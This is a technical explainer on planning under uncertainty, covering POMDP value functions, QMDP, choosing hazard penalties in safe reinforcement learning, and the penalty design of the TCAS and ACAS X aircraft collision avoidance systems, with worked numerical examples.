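Without the sensor, the highest value the robot can get is −4. With a free reading it could get −2.03, an improvement of 1.97. The robot should therefore take the reading if the penalty for doing so is less than 1.97, and here the penalty is 1.

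The robot would do better with a perfect sensor. If it always knew its position, it would take the detour when near the stairs and go ahead otherwise, for an average value of 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.3. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) defines the value of information as the gap between this fully observed value and the best value under uncertainty, and treats it as the most that perfect sensing could add.

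For the robot, the gap is 3.03 − 1.3 = 1.73. The penalty for looking accounts for 1 of that, and a more accurate sensor would not remove it. Sensor errors account for the other 0.73, so a more accurate sensor with the same penalty is worth at most 0.73 per trip.

### The tiger problem, worked through

The same calculation explains the best policy in the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. Listening has a reward of −1 and is right 85% of the time. Opening a door has a reward of −100 if the tiger is behind it and +10 if not.

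With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still worse than the reward of −1 for listening again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the belief rises to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7, so the agent needs two agreeing readings before it opens a door.

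An agent with one action left should open a door if its belief about the tiger's side is above 0.90, the point at which the expected reward for opening exceeds the −1 for listening. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent with two actions left should listen first, however confident it is. The tiger is placed at random again after each door is opened, so an agent that opened a door first would know nothing about the tiger's new position and would have to use its last action to listen. If it listens first, it can use its last action to open a door with more evidence.

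The benefit of listening also takes time to appear. Starting from complete uncertainty, the best total is −1 with one action left and −2 with two, because a single reading isn't enough to justify opening a door. A planner that looked only two steps ahead would therefore count listening only as a loss. With three actions, the agent can listen twice and then open a door if the readings agree, which they do with probability 0.745. The best total then rises to about 2.7.

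Cassandra and colleagues reduced the penalty for opening the tiger's door in an earlier version of the problem. With a smaller penalty, the best policy was to listen only once before choosing a door, and with an even smaller one, it was to choose without listening at all. The penalty therefore affects how much evidence an agent gathers as well as which door it opens.

### Why the value is made of straight lines

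Consider a complete plan, such as "look, then take the detour if the sensor reads 'near' and go ahead if it reads 'far'". The plan has a fixed expected value in each true state:

| Plan | Value if near | Value if far |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −50 | −1 |
| Detour | −4 | −4 |
| Look, then Detour on "near" and Go on "far" | −9.6 | −2.3 |

The robot doesn't know its state, so it averages the values in each row, weighted by its belief. When it assigns probability 0.1 to near, the last row gives 0.1 × (−9.6) + 0.9 × (−2.3) = −3.03, as before. The value of every plan is a straight line when plotted against the belief.

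The best value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. Go is highest when the belief in near is below about 0.031, the plan that starts with Look is highest from there to about 0.233, and Detour is highest above that. The top edge of these lines is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it consists of straight segments and bends upwards. If the robot may look more than once, further plans add segments, and looking stays worthwhile up to a belief of about 0.25.

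The lines stay straight even though Bayes' rule is not linear, since it divides by the probability of the observation. The lecture notes *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* show that the Bellman equation multiplies the value of each new belief by that same probability, which cancels the division.

The shape also explains why information has value. An agent that is certain of its state can choose the right action for it, while an uncertain agent has to choose an action that is tolerable in several states. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, becoming more certain is worthwhile only when the gain in value exceeds the reward given up to achieve it.

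If the agent acts for a finite number of steps, a finite set of lines describes the best value exactly. If it never stops, the best value is still convex but may take infinitely many line segments to describe.

### Why exact solutions are hard

An action's value is hard to compute from a belief because the number of possible plans can grow quickly. Lauri and colleagues report that, in the worst case, adding one step at the start turns n plans for the remaining steps into |A| × n^|Ω| plans, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. Each new plan consists of a first action and one old plan for each observation that might follow.

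The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of these plans are not the best at any belief, so an algorithm can discard them before considering longer ones. Only five of the 27 two-step plans need to be kept. But finding the plans to discard takes a lot of computation, and sometimes too many remain. Hauskrecht tried three exact methods on a maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight observations, and none could solve it.

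There is a limit to how much better algorithms can help in general. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) cites a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that exact planning is PSPACE-hard, even when observations contain no randomness. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for all of those problems. Similar results hold for approximate solutions with a guaranteed accuracy. The 2026 paper gives a faster method for a restricted class of POMDPs. For discounted problems that never end, Hauskrecht reports that no algorithm can answer the corresponding yes-or-no question in every case.

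These are worst cases, and a designer's problem may be much easier. Still, most planners have to stop looking ahead at some point and estimate the value of whatever comes afterwards. If a planner counted everything after its last step as zero, a robot with one step left would choose to look, with a penalty of 1, rather than take a detour, with a penalty of 4, because the planner would leave out the delivery the robot still had to make.

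### QMDP

One popular estimate is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced under that name. It starts by solving the easier problem in which the agent always sees its state. This gives a value Q_MDP(s,a) for each action in each state. QMDP then averages these values over the belief and picks the action with the highest average:

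Q_QMDP(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s,a)

The average fully accounts for the agent's current uncertainty, so QMDP avoids the error of acting on the most likely state. However, it wrongly treats all uncertainty about the state as if it would disappear after one action, because Q_MDP(s,a) is calculated for an agent that can see its state and acts optimally from the next step onwards.

To show the effect, we can add a fourth action, Wait, which has a reward of −0.5 and gives no information about the state. In the fully observed problem, the robot can get −4 near the stairs and −1 far from them. The QMDP scores at the starting belief are as follows.

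| Action | Fully observed value if near | Fully observed value if far | QMDP score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −50 | −1 | −5.9 | −5.9 |
| Detour | −4 | −4 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Look | −5 | −2 | −2.3 | −3.03 |
| Wait | −4.5 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −3.53 |

The true values assume that the robot acts as well as it can afterwards. QMDP scores Wait above Look because it treats them as equally informative and Wait loses less reward. But waiting leaves the belief at 0.1, so at the next step the scores are the same and the robot waits again. After eight steps it has lost as much reward as it would have by taking the detour, and it keeps waiting forever. Waiting keeps this robot off the stairs, but it would be much worse for a robot standing in a road.

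Without Wait, QMDP averages −3.13 here, close to the best possible −3.03. The robot looks at the start, goes ahead after a "far" reading and looks again after a "near" one, though the second look is a mistake. It looks because QMDP wrongly assumes that the uncertainty will disappear, and looking is the lowest-penalty way to put off the decision until then. So a designer could test QMDP, find that the robot senses sensibly, and then break it by adding a seemingly harmless action.

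QMDP puts no value on gaining information, but it can choose an investigative action for other reasons, so both sides of a disagreement in the literature are right. Cassandra and colleagues write that QMDP policies do not act to gain information, and *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) says that planners of this kind have no motivation to do so. Hauskrecht points out that a QMDP controller may still choose an investigative action.

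In the tiger problem, QMDP can open a door too early. An agent that could see the tiger would gain 10 at every step, wherever the tiger was, so QMDP assigns the same future value to every action and compares only the immediate rewards. It opens a door when its belief that the tiger is behind the other one passes 0.90. With a sensor that is right 85% of the time, QMDP opens a door once one side has a lead of two readings over the other, which is also the best policy. With a sensor that is right 65% of the time, a lead of four readings gives a belief of 0.92, so QMDP opens a door, while the best policy of Kaelbling and colleagues waits for a lead of five. If the agent could also choose to wait, with a reward of −0.5, QMDP would never listen.

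An agent can't do better with less information, so, as Hauskrecht proves, QMDP never gives a belief less than its true value. This is a problem for a designer worried about hazards, because the method can understate future penalties. The value of any policy the robot can carry out provides a lower bound. The robot can always take the detour, which is worth −4, so its true best value must lie between −4 and the QMDP score of −1.8. A large gap between the two bounds gives the designer reason to distrust the QMDP score.

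### Using QMDP anyway, and repairing it

Designers still use QMDP, including in aircraft collision avoidance, because it takes little more computation than solving the fully observed problem. It works well when ordinary operation reveals the state, but Lauri and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that need deliberate information gathering.

The same assumption appears in newer methods. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä (2025) find it in many deep reinforcement learning methods and write that information gathering then becomes "incidental, rather than intentional". Their method simulates the observations an agent might receive and how its belief would change, so the agent can learn to seek information without a bonus for it.

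The name QMDP can also refer to different rules. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026), which uses QMDP to choose physical prompts for people learning a movement, describes drawing one state at random from the belief and taking the best action for that state. Under this rule, the delivery robot would choose Go nine times in ten and have a 0.045 chance of falling. The rule may do little harm when a bad choice only wastes a prompt, but it isn't suitable near a staircase.

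The most direct repair is to use the Bellman equation for a few steps and QMDP only for what comes after. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) tests this on a small problem with two hidden situations. Two actions reveal nothing and earn 1 if they match the situation, while another earns nothing but senses the situation with a set accuracy. Plain QMDP never senses and earns half of the possible reward, no better than guessing. One step of lookahead makes no difference. With three steps, the planner comes very close to the best result if the sensor is right at least 75% of the time. If the sensor is right only 65% of the time, the three-step planner still never senses.

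The delivery robot also needs to plan three steps ahead. With two steps, it scores Wait at −2.8 and Look at −2.94, so it waits. With three, Wait falls to −3.3 and Look to −3.03, so it looks. Each extra step makes the planner count one more wait before the uncertainty disappears, so the depth it needs depends on the penalty for waiting. If that penalty were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the robot would need seventeen steps. With three actions and two observations, a planner that checks every sequence of actions and observations would have to check about 17 trillion sequences of that length. Planners for larger problems therefore sample some of the sequences, and the sample may leave out a rare hazard.

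Hauskrecht's fast informed bound is another estimate, which takes some account of the observations and is at least as accurate as QMDP. In effect, it assumes that the agent will learn which state it has just left, instead of which state it is in now. This helps when actions have uncertain effects, but it doesn't help the delivery robot, whose position stays the same when it looks or waits. Learning its previous position would also tell the robot its current one, so Wait would still score −1.8 and Look −2.3.

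Melo and Ribeiro (2015) instead change the reward, adding an entropy-based term to the fully observed problem so that actions that gather information score better. They then use the solution much as QMDP does. Most of the computation happens in advance, which keeps the method fast enough for real-time use, but the designer has to choose a weight for the information reward. With the Bellman equation, the value of information follows from the penalties themselves, so a designer who has enough compute for the extra lookahead should probably try that first.

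## How large a penalty has to be

So far a fall has had a severity of 100, with no justification for that number. A designer can test it by working out how much it would have to change before the robot acted differently.

### Break-even points

If the robot can't look, it has to choose between Go and Detour. Let w be the severity of a fall. When the robot assigns probability 0.1 to near, Go has an expected penalty of 0.05w for falls plus 0.9 for the wet floor, while Detour has a penalty of 4. The two are equal when w is 62, so the robot takes the detour if w is higher and goes ahead if it is lower.

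For any belief p in near, the break-even severity is 2 + 6/p. At a severity of 100, the threshold belief is about 6.1%, as before.

| Belief in near | Severity at which the robot starts to take the detour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 602 |

By the same rule, any precaution is worth taking when the reduction in a hazard's probability, multiplied by the penalty for that hazard, exceeds the reward given up. The detour gives up 4 in reward but avoids 0.9 in wet-floor penalties, so its net loss is 3.1, and it removes a 5% chance of a fall. Dividing 3.1 by 0.05 again gives 62, so the detour is worth taking if the penalty for a fall is greater than 62. Only the ratios matter, so multiplying every reward and penalty by ten would not change the robot's behavior.

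If the robot can look, there are more break-even points. The table gives the best plan at a starting belief of 0.1.

| Severity of a fall | Best plan | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | Go at once | 5% |
| 36 to 239 | Look once, then go on "far" and detour on "near" | 0.5% |
| 239 to 742 | Look until "far" readings lead by two, but detour as soon as "near" readings lead | 0.055% |
| Above 742 | Detour at once | 0 |

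The severity of 100 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without changing the plan. Raising the severity at first makes the robot take more readings, but above 742 it takes none, because becoming confident enough to go ahead would require more readings than are worth taking.

A designer who knows how much harm a fall does should set the penalty to match, even if the robot then takes some risks. Often nobody knows the harm, and the designer only wants the robot to avoid falls whenever it can. The designer can then try a range of ratios and compare the results, as designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have done, or look for a penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough.

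### A guarantee when nothing is uncertain

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives such a penalty for an agent that sees its state and whose actions have predictable effects. In its example, a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time is in an "irrecoverable" state, even though it hasn't hit anybody yet. The paper counts an action as unsafe if it leads to a hazard or to an irrecoverable state.

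Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the hazard. Rewards for the task lie between r_min and r_max. Once the agent is in the hazard it stays there and receives −C at every step. An agent that takes an unsafe action can therefore earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C for ever. With discounting, the total is

r_max (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − C γ^H/(1 − γ)

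An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if the unsafe total is smaller than the safe one, which means that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an H of 10, C has to exceed about 0.106. The agent incurs this small penalty at every step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 on arrival, just enough to cancel ten steps of the highest reward.

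The required penalty C rises quickly with H, the longest time the hazard can take to arrive, because discounting shrinks the penalty before the agent reaches the hazard. C has to exceed 1.7 when H is 100 and 151 when H is 500.

The bound is also cautious because it compares the best possible unsafe behaviour with the worst possible safe behaviour. If the agent in the example could get a reward of 0.5 per step while staying safe, losing that reward would be enough to deter it without a penalty.

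Thomas and colleagues built this into a learning algorithm that recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. They tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to move forward without touching the ground with its head. The algorithm's rewards were similar to or higher than those of several other safe-learning methods, and it had far fewer accidents.

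Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, show more generally that for deterministic systems, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty always makes the best controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. The same penalty also makes it the best of all the controllers that do so. Any larger penalty works too, but they usually can't calculate the smallest one that would be enough. Massiani et al. (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that adding penalties to an ordinary learning problem can make it approximate one with strict safety constraints as closely as the designer likes.

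### When actions have random effects

The delivery robot doesn't meet these conditions even when its location is certain, because Go makes it fall only half the time. When actions have random effects, the agent has to compare different probabilities of a hazard, and the penalty has to be larger when those probabilities are close together.

An appendix by Thomas and colleagues sketches an extension to this case. They call an action dangerous if it leads to a hazard with probability at least p, however well the agent behaves afterwards. They assume that the agent reaches the hazard within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγ^H − p, so q has to be larger than p. But they also write that q can't be larger than p, and if so, no penalty satisfies their conditions when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

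The extension works if there is a gap between the risks of safe and dangerous actions. Suppose every safe action carries a risk below 1% and every dangerous one a risk of at least 5% within ten steps. With the same rewards and discount factor as before, C has to exceed about 27 per step, roughly 250 times the figure for predictable actions.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take a different route to a guaranteed penalty. They consider tasks that always end, either safely or in a hazard, and they define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in a hazard as small as possible from every state. Their "Minmax penalty" depends on two properties of the environment:

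- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it.
- The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, they find the state where the two differ most in their probability of ending safely. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. (This is a different C from the penalty of Thomas and colleagues.)

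The reward for entering a hazard is then the lower of R_min and

(R_min − R_max) × D/C

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. A long task needs a larger penalty because the agent can save more by ending it early. Low controllability needs a larger penalty because a safer policy then removes only a little risk. The definition of C has to leave out pairs of policies that are equally safe, since any environment with two equally safe routes would otherwise have a controllability of zero and an infinite penalty.

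The paper's simplest example is a chain of four states. The agent starts one step from a hazard and two steps from the goal, and every step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the hazard is also only 1, the agent does best to enter it immediately, because the safe route has a total penalty of 2. The agent takes the safe route only when the hazard penalty is above 2. The chain has a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1, for which the formula also gives a threshold of 2.

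The same thing can happen by accident in larger systems. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) studies robots that learn the cost of different routes through a warehouse. In an early version, one learning method steered robots towards crashes because it estimated low costs for actions it hadn't tried, and a crashed robot incurred no further costs. Adding a penalty for crashing fixed this.

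### Is the Minmax penalty the smallest that works?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that, for any task rewards in the range, the best policy is safe if the penalty for every hazard is larger than the Minmax penalty and unsafe if it is smaller. The claim about smaller penalties is too strong, and their own chain is a counterexample.

Suppose the agent gets 10 for reaching the goal and its actions have predictable effects. The safe route is then worth 9, so the agent will head for the goal even if the hazard carries no penalty. The formula still gives a penalty of 22, because the highest reward is now 10 and the lowest is −1.

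The claim also fails without a goal reward. In the random version of the chain, each action at the start has the other action's effect with some probability, here 0.25. The agent also gets stuck for a step with the same probability when it is halfway to the goal. Heading for the goal has an expected penalty of 1.75 from steps plus 0.25w from the hazard, where w is the hazard penalty. Heading for the hazard has an expected penalty of about 0.58 plus 0.75w. Heading for the goal is better once w passes about 2.33, but the Minmax penalty is 4. A penalty of 3 would therefore make the agent safe, which the theorem rules out.

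So the formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but a smaller one may also work. Consistent with this, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later account of the work, redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that produces safe policies regardless of the task rewards. It uses diameter and controllability only to bound that penalty. Estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

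### Learning the penalty

Calculating the diameter and controllability requires comparing every policy, which is practical only in tiny environments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty. As the agent learns, it tracks the lowest and highest values it has assigned to any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty for entering a hazard. This estimate leaves out controllability, but they expect the penalty to grow anyway in a random environment, because each accident lowers the values the agent assigns and widens the range.

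The test used a small grid with a patch of lava next to the starting point. Reaching the goal added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.1. In the main version, a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. The results are averages over 70 runs. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led the agent into the lava and large ones slowed its learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well. It ranged from roughly 1.25 to 2.75 and was larger when moves were more random. The agent still fell into the lava more often in those cases, because no penalty could prevent the random moves.

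A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles, and any collision ended the attempt. Over ten runs, robots trained with the learned penalty collided far less often than those trained with an ordinary learning algorithm or with two algorithms that tried to keep collisions under a set limit, but they also earned less reward. The ordinary algorithm did poorly partly because its penalty for a collision was only 1, which was too small. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, making up to half of the robot's actions random had little effect on its collision rate.

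Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) still use this 2023 method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, setting the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. They report safe policies in complex control tasks and note that the method adds no settings for the designer to tune.

### When the state is hidden

All these guarantees assume that the agent can see its state and so knows which actions are dangerous. In the break-even table, a robot that knows it is near the stairs takes the detour at any severity above 8. A designer who tested the robot only in a simulator that revealed its position might conclude that a severity of 20 was more than enough. But at that severity, a robot with a belief of 0.1 that it is near the stairs would go straight ahead and fall on 5% of its trips.

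The break-even severity also has no upper limit, because it keeps rising as the belief in near approaches zero. Whatever severity the designer chooses, the robot will take the risk if its belief in near is low enough. This is usually reasonable, since a robot that avoided every place where there might be a staircase would never reach its destination.

At a given belief, a finite severity can still remove the risk if a perfectly safe action is available. At the starting belief of 0.1, any severity above 742 removes it, because the robot can take the detour. If the designer removes Detour and leaves only Go and Look, the severity makes no difference. The robot has to go eventually, and looking doesn't change its 5% chance of a fall, so it might as well go at once.

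Looking helps again if the robot has a choice of routes. Suppose that it stands at a fork, and the stairs are equally likely to be on the left or the right. The route with the stairs makes it fall half the time, and the other is safe. The sensor is the same as before, so every extra reading in favour of one side divides the odds that this side has the stairs by nine. The robot should keep looking until one side has a large enough lead, which depends on the severity of a fall:

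| Severity of a fall | Lead needed before moving | Chance of a fall | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | None | 25% | 0 |
| 5 to 33 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 33 to 240 | 2 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| 240 to about 2,070 | 3 | 0.07% | 3.7 |

No penalty, however large, makes the robot as safe as possible. The robot always stops looking at some point, and one more agreeing reading would have made a fall less likely. A safe policy in the sense of Nangue Tasse and colleagues doesn't exist here, because for every policy that eventually moves, another looks for longer and falls less often. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

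In this example, making a fall about nine times less likely takes only one or two more looks on average. If glare caused the same sensor error every time, though, a higher severity would lead to more looks but add very little safety.

A large penalty also can't make up for a planner that doesn't account for how the hazard arises. In the warehouse experiments of Arief and colleagues, a crash carried a penalty of 80, and robots sometimes slipped sideways into an area where they could hit people. With this penalty, the best possible policy still had contact on 1.6% of trips, while a planner that ignored the effects of slipping had contact on 27%.

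### Penalties that are too large

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. They warn that an enormous one can cause poor exploration and numerical problems in practice, although it would not harm an ideal planner in the deterministic case. Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fixed C by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer accidents, but the robots took longer to learn their tasks.

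The effect can be worse when a hazard doesn't end the task. In another version of the Safety Gym test, the robot could pass through hazards, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues applied the learned penalty at every step it spent inside one. The robot spent less time in hazards than under the other methods, but it struggled to earn rewards.

With a large enough penalty, an agent may refuse to act at all. Suppose the delivery robot can't look, the detour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall, and the robot can refuse a delivery for a penalty of 20. It will refuse once the severity of a fall passes 16,000. Almost everything a robot does carries some small risk, so a designer who sets the severity at a million as a precaution may get a robot that stays in its charging station.

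Refusing can be useful if someone else can take over. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from anything unfamiliar. If the expected value of its best plan drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another AI system.

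For example, suppose the agent's best plan earns 1 at every step, except for a small chance of earning −L forever. The agent hands over control when that chance reaches 2% if L is 99, or 0.2% if L is 999. The extra caution from a larger L may slow the agent down. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short of its best mentor while it learns, and the limit includes terms that grow with the square and the cube of L.

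A very large penalty for one hazard also makes the agent neglect the others. If a fall has a severity of 10,000 and a wet floor still has a severity of 5, the robot will take a route where it is certain to slide across a wet floor to avoid a one-in-1,999 chance of a fall. Small errors in the estimated risk of a fall then matter more than the wet floor does. If the true risk is 0.5% and a planner estimates it from 1,000 simulated trips, the estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.2 percentage points. At a severity of 100, this error changes the expected penalty by about 0.2, which hardly matters. At 10,000, the change is about 22, more than five times the reward lost by taking the detour, so sampling error may determine which route the robot takes.

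Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat every hazard as equally bad, but suggest that designers could multiply the Minmax penalty by a smaller weight for less serious hazards, so that breaking a vase would count for less than hitting a baby. However, the reduced penalties would fall below the level that the theorem covers, so the agent might break the vase whenever that was the quickest way to finish.

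## A worked case: penalties in aircraft collision avoidance

Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote TCAS as a large set of rules. It projects both aircraft's paths forward in straight lines. If the aircraft are about to come too close, it picks the vertical direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough.

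Straight-line projections predict flight paths poorly when someone does something unexpected. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead because an air traffic controller had told them to. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had reversed its instruction to the other crew.

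The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), designed to replace TCAS, chooses its advice by minimizing expected penalties. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems as international standards. ACAS X has the same problem as the delivery robot, on a larger scale. Its sensors are imperfect, the disaster it must avoid is rare, and taking precautions has drawbacks.

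### The price of an alert

The penalties in ACAS X grew out of a very simple cost function. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, define the cost of an encounter between two aircraft as

c = C + λA

C is 1 if the aircraft have a near mid-air collision, meaning they come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A is 1 if the system tells the pilots to manoeuvre. Otherwise each is 0. Near-collisions stand in for actual collisions but include many more events, since Katz and colleagues estimate that a near-collision has less than a one in ten chance of being an actual collision.

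Each penalty applies at most once per encounter, so the expected total penalty is the probability of a near-collision plus λ times the probability of an alert. The state needs no extra flag for alerts because it already records which advisory the system has issued.

Alerts need a penalty because otherwise nothing would discourage the system from issuing them constantly. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, quotes Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as saying that a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory be perfectly safe. However, pilots would soon stop trusting it. Castle's example weights are −1 for a near-collision and −0.01 for an alert, the same ratio as the robot's penalties for falling and looking. The textbook example *Aircraft Collision Avoidance* also uses 1 and 0.01, though it applies the smaller penalty to any change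 of advisory.

If the system has one last chance to alert, it should do so when the alert lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than λ. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest that designers may struggle to set λ by weighing alerts against near-collisions, and that it may be better to choose whichever λ produces the desired level of safety. A regulator may not know how many unwanted alerts are as bad as one near-collision, but can say how safe a new system has to be.

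### Choosing a point on the curve

The designer can find that λ by plotting a system operating characteristic curve. Kochenderfer and colleagues did this for a simplified problem in which two aircraft approach each other head-on, 20 seconds from their closest point. They varied λ from 0 to 1, computed the best policy for each value and ran 10,000 simulated encounters with each policy. They plotted the share of encounters without a near-collision against the share with an alert.

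With λ so high that the system almost never alerted, about 80% of encounters still ended without a near-collision. With a low λ, this rose to as much as 99%, but the system alerted far more often. A designer can choose the λ that meets a safety target, or take the highest alert rate that pilots will tolerate and find the safest policy at that rate.

Another version of the curve plots successful alerts against unnecessary ones. To decide whether an alert was necessary, the researchers reran the encounter with the same random numbers but without the system. If the aircraft missed each other anyway, the alert was unnecessary.

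An appendix to the report proves that each policy on an ideal curve is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy has fewer near-collisions with the same alert rate, or fewer alerts with the same rate of near-collisions. If another policy did better on one measure and no worse on the other, its expected cost would be lower, so the first policy could not have had the lowest cost.

The proof doesn't determine which point the designer should choose, and it applies only to exact solutions of a correct model. The researchers had to divide the continuous state space into a grid of about 2.1 million states, which affected the results. At the lowest noise level, their computed policies never got the rate of near-collisions below 0.6%. Simpler rules, which alerted when the estimated probability of a near-collision passed a threshold, reduced it to zero in the simulations by alerting often enough.

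### A first comparison with TCAS

Kochenderfer and colleagues then tested the logic in 500,000 more realistic encounters, generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. They set λ to 0.1. Only one aircraft in each encounter had a collision avoidance system.

| | No system | TCAS | Optimized logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters | 311 | 17 | 42 |
| Risk ratio (near-collisions compared with no system) | 1 | 0.055 | 0.136 |
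| Part of the risk ratio due to near-collisions the system caused | – | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Encounters with an alert | 0 | 51.1% | 13.1% |

TCAS was safer, but the optimized logic issued fewer alerts. With λ at 0.1, the expected cost per encounter is about 0.051 for TCAS and 0.013 for the optimized logic, but only 0.003 with no system. The optimized logic therefore did worse than no system on the cost function it was built to minimize.

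One reason is that the logic modelled only vertical motion. It assumed every approaching aircraft was on a horizontal collision course, so it alerted for aircraft that would have passed safely to one side. The other reason is that λ was set to 0.1, which makes ten alerts as bad as one near-collision. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio, and the report calls the same value arbitrary when it first uses it.

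Based on the figures in the table, the optimized logic beats having no system only if λ is below about 0.02. TCAS beats the optimized logic only if λ is below about 0.0007, which makes one near-collision as bad as 1,500 alerts. People are unlikely to arrive at these thresholds by introspection, which is a good argument for choosing λ from its results. Those results should come from the realistic simulation, because the curve from the simplified problem would not have shown the unnecessary alerts.

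Two of the simulated encounters show where the systems differed. In the first, both aircraft were flying level until the one with the collision avoidance system began to climb towards the other. Three seconds later, TCAS issued an alert not to climb. The pilots obeyed, but the aircraft still nearly collided. With the optimized logic, an alert to descend came two seconds earlier than the TCAS alert, and the aircraft stayed apart.

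In the second, the other aircraft was climbing at about 1,800 feet per minute, and the optimized logic advised the pilots to descend past it. This seemed reasonable until the other aircraft levelled off. The early version of the logic couldn't change an advisory once issued, so the descent continued into a near-collision. TCAS also advised a descent but later advised a faster one, and the aircraft passed safely. The optimized logic needed additional actions to do the same, which no choice of λ could provide.

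### The table and the belief

The standardized system penalizes near-collisions, new alerts, and strengthening or reversing its own advice. It handles uncertainty about outcomes in one stage and uncertainty about the current state in another.

The first stage takes place long before the flight. A computer solves the fully observed problem, in which the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known but their future movements and the pilots' reactions are random. The result is a table with the expected cost of every advisory in every state. In the version that gives vertical advice, Katz and colleagues list five variables for the state:

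- the difference in altitude between the aircraft
- the vertical speed of the system's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the previous advisory
- the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation

The last variable represents all the horizontal motion, which vertical advice can't control. This keeps the table small. In 2012 the table took about ten minutes to compute on a desktop computer and filled about 300 megabytes.

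The second stage runs once per second during flight. The surveillance software represents the belief as a set of possible states, each with a weight. For each advisory, ACAS X looks up the costs in these states, interpolating between table entries, and takes their weighted average. This is the QMDP rule, with the computationally intensive part done in advance.

The system then adds some online penalties that aren't in the table. For example, it penalizes advice to descend when the aircraft is close to the ground, which the table can't do because it contains the altitude difference between the two aircraft but not their height above the ground. Online penalties also stop two equipped aircraft from selecting the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address selects first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other adds a large penalty to every advisory that would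 violate it.

Online costs let engineers add a requirement without adding another variable to the table, but the table's estimates of the future don't include these costs. An aircraft descending towards the height at which the system stops advising descents will still get values calculated as if that advice will be available later. A penalty that often changes what the agent can do next probably belongs in the planning model instead.

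### Two regions of silence

A chart of the optimal policy, with time to collision on one axis and relative altitude on the other, has a large region where the system alerts. Katz and colleagues point out two notches in this region where the system does not alert, even though the aircraft are close in altitude.

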